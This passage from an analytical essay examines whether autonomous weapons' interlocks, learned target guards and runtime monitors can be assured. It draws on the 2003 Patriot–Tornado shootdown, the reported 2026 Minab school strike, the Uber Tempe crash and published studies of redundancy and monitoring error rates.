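Suppose that a weapon carries out 10,000 engagements. Its interlock wrongly permits a release once in a million engagements, a rate borrowed from the fuze standard. Its target profile matches a protected person or object inside the commander's limits once in 500. The expected numbers of wrongful releases are:

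from the interlock: 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01
from the target profile: 10,000 × 1/500 = 20

Improving the interlock would barely change the total. If its failure rate fell a thousandfold, to the one in a billion that the nuclear criteria use for normal environments, its contribution would fall from 0.01 wrongful releases to 0.00001, and the 20 caused by profile errors would remain. Halving the profile's error rate would prevent ten of those. Engineers would have to cut that error rate by a factor of 2,000 to bring the profile's contribution down to 0.01.

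If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 engagements without a wrong match is (499/500)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The interlock has about a 99 per cent chance of completing them without a failure. An investigator could therefore inspect the interlock after each of the 20 wrongful releases and find it working correctly every time.

As with the tanks and construction vehicles, the rate of one in 500 depends on what is in the area. If all the wrong matches are civilian lookalikes, the same weapon would make about two wrong matches instead of 20 in an area with a tenth as many lookalikes. An interlock that keeps the weapon in such an area prevents about 18 wrongful releases, but the benefit comes from the choice of area. Once the interlock has a failure rate of one in a million, making it more dependable prevents almost no more wrongful releases.

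A system can also perform much worse in some conditions than its average error rate suggests. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Current software may do better, but a commander planning an attack in fog still needs to know how often the system errs in those conditions.

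### The British Tornado shot down in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence published the board's findings in 2004.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile by comparing the aircraft's track with criteria for speed, path and other characteristics. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, and it counted their breadth as a contributory factor.

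These criteria were an example of an insufficiency of specification. The computer applied them as written, and a friendly aircraft descending to land met them. An engineer who compared the computer's output with its specification would have found no error.

The Tornado, however, did have a fault. Its identification transponder, which should have replied to the Patriot battery's electronic challenge, was not working. The crew challenged the track, received no answer and fired in self-defence. In ISO's terms, the failed transponder was part of the triggering condition, because it was a circumstance outside the weapon that exposed the weakness of the broad criteria. Either tighter criteria or a working transponder might have saved the Tornado.

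The transponder check was a simple interlock, since a valid reply would have stopped the engagement, but the lack of a reply counted in favour of firing. A nuclear strong link has the opposite default and blocks detonation unless it receives the correct signal. The Patriot's designers could not adopt that default, because incoming missiles never reply and a battery that needed a reply before firing would not defend itself.

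The board also examined the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew operated the system much as the army had taught them to, so this was not misuse in ISO's sense.

The Patriot also operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Most of those flights probably never met the criteria for a missile, so this is not the classifier's error rate, but it shows how a rare error can kill people when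 the system has thousands of chances to make it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the Trump administration has not accepted responsibility.

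The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that planners give them, so no weapon selected the school with its own sensors. The case is relevant because, according to press reports, a false record passed through a chain of people and software without any obvious malfunction.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, yet US databases still listed the compound as military. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in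 a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

Before the war, planners entered the site into Palantir's Maven system along with other candidate targets. Maven combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposes which unit should strike a target and how, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes. Its output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

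Accounts of the software's role differ. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed bad intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some users apparently expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had also blamed people. It added that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

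*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) complicates the claim that nobody received a warning. It says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". These alerts may not have been in the software whose users expected warnings. If both accounts are right, officials ignored warnings from one part of the system, while users of another part relied on warnings it never gave.

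Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed. That is compatible with both Palantir's denial and the charge that the software contributed to the deaths. ISO's categories cover hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO expects engineers to evaluate outside information, such as maps, when it can affect safety. By that standard, the old record was a foreseeable triggering condition. A targeting tool that didn't check the age of its records would have an insufficient specification, and users who assumed it did would be overconfident. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions show that such a check was feasible, but they don't show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

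Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up such errors.

An interlock on authorisation, place and time would not have prevented the strike on the school. United Nations investigators concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and that no missile had gone astray (see Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). An authentication code would have confirmed only that nobody had altered the false record on its way to the missile.

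A different interlock might have worked. It could inhibit release unless someone had verified the target's record within, say, the previous six months:

permit = (mission approved) AND (today's date − date of last verification ≤ 180 days)

This rule is deterministic and needs no perception. It would in effect turn the alerts CNN's sources described into a block. But it checks only a date, so a hurried officer could update the date without looking at new images, and a school that opened last month could still appear as a barracks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports another proposal from targeting experts, which is to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. That would probably have flagged this school, but it would miss a school that isn't on any public map.

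The Pentagon has not published its findings. The California television station KEYT reported that Central Command received the results of an independent investigation in April and then examined the matter further. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the document until after the November elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The account of what happened inside the US military therefore rests mainly on unnamed officials, and the full report could change how much weight each cause deserves.

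In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Torpey reports. It concluded that US forces had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US State Department rejected the report. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. For both the mission and Human Rights Watch, the legal question is what people should have checked, so showing that the software had no fault would not settle it.

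### How far the comparison with cars goes

An automated car that cannot continue safely can slow down and pull over. ISO calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition and compares it to the safe state a car should reach after a fault. The closest equivalent for a weapon is to hold its fire. This works fairly well for a drone looking for tanks, since missing a tank is usually less harmful than killing a family. It works badly for a ship's gun when an incoming missile is four seconds away, because holding fire may kill the crew. Holding fire is no longer possible once a missile has been launched, and the missile will come down somewhere unless it can destroy itself over empty ground.

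Stopping also helps only when the system detects uncertainty. The Patriot's computer detected none, because the Tornado met every criterion.

A car often has time to recover from a mistake. If its camera misses a pedestrian in one image and detects her in the next, the car can brake slightly harder and nobody is hurt. Engineers can therefore accept brief errors. A weapon can also require several consistent images before it fires. After release, however, a correct identification helps only if the weapon can still break off the attack.

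A more serious difference is that in war, an enemy searches for the unknown hazardous scenarios and can create new ones. Other drivers can be careless, but they rarely study a car's software to make the car crash. ISO 21448 leaves hacking to another standard, and its definition of misuse excludes using the system with intent to cause harm.

Camouflage already hampers automatic targeting in Ukraine. A Ukrainian quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. Missing a target does not violate the safety property, but an enemy who can hide a real target can often make something else resemble one.

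ISO's requirement to monitor a product in service matters more for weapons than for cars, because a measured error rate may not hold once the enemy adapts. The requirement is also harder to meet for weapons, since the people who could report an error may be dead or behind enemy lines.

Finally, a weapon is meant to do harm, so releasing it may be the intended function in one case and a catastrophe in another. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the legal test for whether the target and the harm to people around it are lawful. Engineers don't need such a test to recognise hazardous behaviour in a car, because a car should never run into a pedestrian. ISO's method can organise the search for cases in which a weapon would fail the legal test, but the analyst has to supply the test.

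Car makers can start from traffic statistics when they set an acceptance criterion, because society already tolerates a certain rate of accidents. The law of targeting has no agreed rate of mistaken attacks, and under the rule of proportionality a rate such as one in 500 might be acceptable for one mission and not for another.

### The distinction in military safety work

Military rules recognise hazards that arise without a malfunction, but do not always separate them from malfunctions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses "failure" for both, and lists malfunctions and coding errors as causes alongside decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety, defines a mishap by its result, such as an unintentional death, so a mistaken attack by a weapon that is working correctly can count as one.

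Engineers have difficulty showing that a learned component is safe enough. MIL-STD-882E grades software by how much control it has and how severe the consequences of an error could be, and higher grades require more work. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, apply this scheme to learned software for the US Navy. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe gets the highest grade, which requires engineers to analyse the code itself. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that this would probably be impossible for a learned component, because reading its code does not explain its behaviour and nobody can test every input. They judge the standard's methods inadequate for such functions.

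The worked example is fictional but resembles a weapon. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one particular person. They navigate by satellite until they are near the recipient, and then a neural network steers them using visible and infrared images. Other people in the area look very similar to the recipient from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, even if every component works.

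Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving the learned software less authority. The standard assigns a lower grade, which does not require analysis of the code, if the software shares control with redundant safeguards. In the robots' case, however, a safeguard that checked only the place, the time and the authorisation would let the package go to a bystander who looked like the recipient. To prevent that, the safeguard would also have to recognise the recipient.

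## Can a guard that must perceive the target be assured?

If a weapon's sensors collect enough information to distinguish lawful targets from protected ones, an engineer could put a guard in front of the release mechanism. A guard is a separate, simpler system that checks another system's proposed action and can stop it. To check a target, the guard would have to identify the object from the sensor data. For most targets that takes machine learning, so the guard would contain the same kind of component as the software it checks.

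### Assured and unassured guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) defines assurance as a justified claim that harmful failures will not occur or will occur less often than a stated rate. Engineers normally justify such a claim by understanding how a component works, but they cannot understand a learned component in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on guards.

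In an "assuredly guarded system", the guards use no machine learning. One example is an unmanned aircraft flown by learned software. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, or "geofence". A conventional navigation system measures the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays.

In an unassuredly guarded system, the guards depend on machine learning, usually to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving car is the standard case. Engineers can write down how cars brake and turn, and use this to check each planned manoeuvre. But the check also requires information about nearby vehicles, pedestrians and signs, which comes from machine learning.

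A weapon can have both kinds of guard. Its area limit is a geofence, which engineers can assure in the same way. Checking that the object is a tank, or that its crew has not surrendered, requires learned perception, as the self-driving car's check does.

Some guards avoid the problem by using a cruder measurement. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) describes a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Its guard compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to any obstacle. It doesn't have to recognise people, because every person is also an obstacle and stopping for a box does little harm. On a road, a car that stopped for every object would be of little use, and a laser signal alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

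A guard that blocks release whenever something lies ahead usually won't work for a weapon, because it would also block every attack on a lawful target. The guard instead needs a simple measurement that distinguishes lawful targets from protected objects, such as the speed and path of an incoming shell.

### A sound check on a false picture

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the system classified her after that:

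| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle was travelling along the next lane in the car's direction, and that an unknown object was standing still. Each time the software relabelled the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movements, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's path.

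Suppose the car also had a guard with the rule "block any manoeuvre that would bring the car into another road user's path". If the guard uses the same picture, which shows a bicycle moving along the next lane, it lets the car continue. The rule is correct and the guard applies it correctly, but Herzberg is still in danger.

The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and had enough time to stop: it first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the car's performance. Fortune (2019) quotes the agency's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the failure was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

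Perception was one of several failures. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, was streaming a television show on her phone. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. The car's factory-fitted collision avoidance was switched off during tests. Bloomfield and Rushby add that Uber combined its sensor data in a particularly poor way. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

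A weapon's guard would have the same weakness if it relied on the targeting software to perceive the target. Its own sensors and recognition software would help, but engineers would then have to show how often the guard's recognition software is wrong.

### How many trials a guard needs

The obvious way to find out is to test it. If a guard fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

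e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and demonstrating one in a million takes about three million. If the guard fails once during the test, the one-in-a-million test needs about 4.7 million trials. At one staged encounter a minute, day and night, three million trials would take almost six years.

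The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand video frames of one parked truck don't count as a thousand trials. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) accounts for this when estimating how much data testers would need to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Even on its most favourable assumptions, they would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

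Bloomfield and Rushby set out further conditions. Testers must draw trials in the same proportions as the cases the system will meet in use, and they must know the right answer for each trial. The future must also resemble the past, which an enemy can prevent.

Aircraft makers must meet a stricter requirement, a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion per hour, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Like the designers of nuclear safety devices, they rely mainly on understanding the design. Without that understanding, n hours of operation without failure give only about even odds of another n. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without failure likely.

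This shortcut depends on believing that the component may be free of faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider this unlikely for any learned model in a real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. Nearly all the assurance for a guard with learned perception therefore has to come from trials.

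### Two guards instead of one

A common reply is to use two guards that different teams have built from different data, so that an attack goes ahead only if both permit it. The chance that both wrongly permit the same attack is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If each of two guards fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of cases, or one in 100 million. Testers could check each guard with only 30,000 trials. Fuze designers multiply the failure rates of their two safety features in the same way.

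The result depends almost entirely on the last term. If the second guard also fails in a tenth of the cases that defeat the first, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵:

| When the first guard fails, the second also fails | Both fail | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 cases (independent) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| In a tenth of cases | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
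| In six tenths of cases | 6 in 100,000 | 50,000 |

If the guards share even a tenth of their failures, the pair will fail a thousand times as often as the independent calculation predicts. To rule out that much overlap, testers would have to try the two guards together, and proving a joint failure rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million trials. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence at this level, although testers can support modest confidence in it.

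Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged her several yards. They doubt that any developer's test set included such a case.

The row for 0.6 comes from an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained image-recognition networks with different data, designs and starting values. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. At that level, adding a second guard removes only about 40 per cent of the failures. The networks classified small pictures and handwritten characters, and made errors far more often than once in 10,000 cases, so the figure may not apply to a good guard. Using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation further, but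 not enough to reduce testing as much as independent errors would.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found that separately written programs shared errors even when the task involved no perception. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. AI coding agents wrote the new programs, and 48 passed an initial screening. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

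Diversity still helped. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one, since a vote fails only when at least two programs do (3 × 0.000387² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷).

Two target guards would have more in common than these programs. Their developers would start from the same open-textured legal terms, so both might label an armed shopkeeper as a fighter. If a truck looks the same after an army returns it to its owner, all guards that rely on its appearance fail together. Extra sensors don't always help. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that combining camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar may not protect a car when the same conditions degrade several of them, or when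 software corrupts their data before the system combines it. An enemy can also build a decoy that fools both a camera and a heat sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse learned guards as a middle layer, with a conventional backup behind them. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The middle layer only has to make shutdowns rare. An assured backup can enforce limits on a weapon's area and period, but within those limits there is no backup if the learned guards misidentify a target.

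### What runtime monitors have achieved

Researchers have also tried to detect a learned component's mistakes as they happen. They use a runtime monitor, which is software that raises an alarm when the component's output is probably wrong. Most published tests involve cars, aircraft and robots, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with written limits, and engineers can verify and certify rules of this type. The other two use statistics to detect unusual images and unusual values inside the network. Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. With all three, undetected errors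 fell to 10.5 per cent of the images, but the monitors also rejected 31.1 per cent of the images even though the network had handled them correctly.

The monitors halved the undetected errors, but they accepted only about 59 per cent of the images, and the network was wrong on about 18 per cent of those (10.5/59.2). A weapon that keeps searching until something passes its checks would therefore be almost as likely to be wrong each time it fired as one without the monitors. Dario and colleagues judge that their monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

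Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that flags frames in which a lidar system has missed a road user. The system missed at least one in about 15 per cent of frames. To catch 95 per cent of those frames, the monitor also had to flag 76 per cent of the frames with no miss. To catch 99 per cent, it had to flag more than 90 per cent of them. At the 95 per cent setting, fewer than 4 per cent of the frames it let through contained a miss, down from about 15 per cent without the monitor, but it rejected nearly four fifths of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues used deliberately simple statistics and do not present the monitor as a safety mechanism that could stand alone.

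A monitor with written rules did much better in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025). The rule required a simulated car to keep detecting any nearby pedestrian with high confidence. In 100 difficult scenarios, the car's perception failed without warning 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, although a sample of that size shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6 per cent.

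In both of the failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Confident mislabelling is the mistake that matters most for a weapon, because this kind of monitor would not react if the network confidently labelled a bus as a tank. Yang and Wang also propose a rule that the network must never label a pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can apply that rule only if it already has the correct label, which is available in a simulator but not in the field.

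Results from robots are mixed. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that a monitor caught 15 of 18 failures in a real packing task with no unnecessary recoveries. That task repeats the same known steps, whereas a battlefield changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors just after conditions changed. A monitor with fixed parameters raised an alarm on 44 to 92 per cent of failures, depending on the set of tasks, while one that kept learning did so on 79 to 95 per cent. The learning monitor needs to know how each attempt turned out, and a weapon seldom gets reliable reports of whom it hit. The monitor's behaviour also drifts away from that of the version engineers tested.

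A monitor with a good detection score may still not be worth using. After 1,562 trial runs with robots, *RESCUE* (2026) found that acting on the alarms of highly rated monitors could be a net loss once the analysis included false alarms, timing and the downsides of intervening.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If engineers had a better recogniser of tanks, they would presumably already use it to select targets. A guard could still be more reliable if its task were easier. For an attack on an unattended radar, it might only detect people within 50 metres and inhibit release if it found any, without classifying them as soldiers or civilians. It would still miss people inside a building, and testers would still need about 3/p trials to show how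 often it missed people in the open.

### Assurance by comparison with people

None of this rules out learned guards if the standard is lower than the one for nuclear weapons. Arkin's standard only requires a system to do better than soldiers, so a guard that was wrong once in a hundred cases might be good enough. Gottschalk and colleagues cite a German government ethics committee that similarly required automated driving to have a "positive risk balance", meaning that it causes less harm than human drivers do.

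Such a standard can also be much easier to test. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly attack in 2 per cent of difficult encounters and the system in 1 per cent. With about 2,300 encounters each, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and an army could stage that many. If the rates were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the test would need about 470,000 encounters each. The comparison takes so much testing for cars because people drive hundreds of millions of kilometres for each death they cause.

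Nobody has published a reliable error rate for soldiers, but the Australian cadets often shot a man holding a camera, which suggests that the rate can be high in hard cases. The public may also expect more of machines. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year.

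A fair comparison would test people and the system in the same kinds of encounter, with the true status of each target established independently. Each should have the information and time available in battle. Researchers should count unlawful attacks separately from failures to attack lawful targets, because a system can reduce unlawful attacks simply by firing less. They should also test soldiers who use the same recognition software as an aid. If those soldiers make the fewest mistakes, the system's advantage over unaided soldiers is a poor reason to remove the person.

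The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. A system that makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but carries out ten times as many attacks, would make five times as many mistakes. Its mistakes may also be correlated. A soldier who mistakes tripods for rifles endangers only the people he meets, but a thousand copies of the same software would make that mistake wherever someone set up a tripod, until an engineer found the fault and updated them all.
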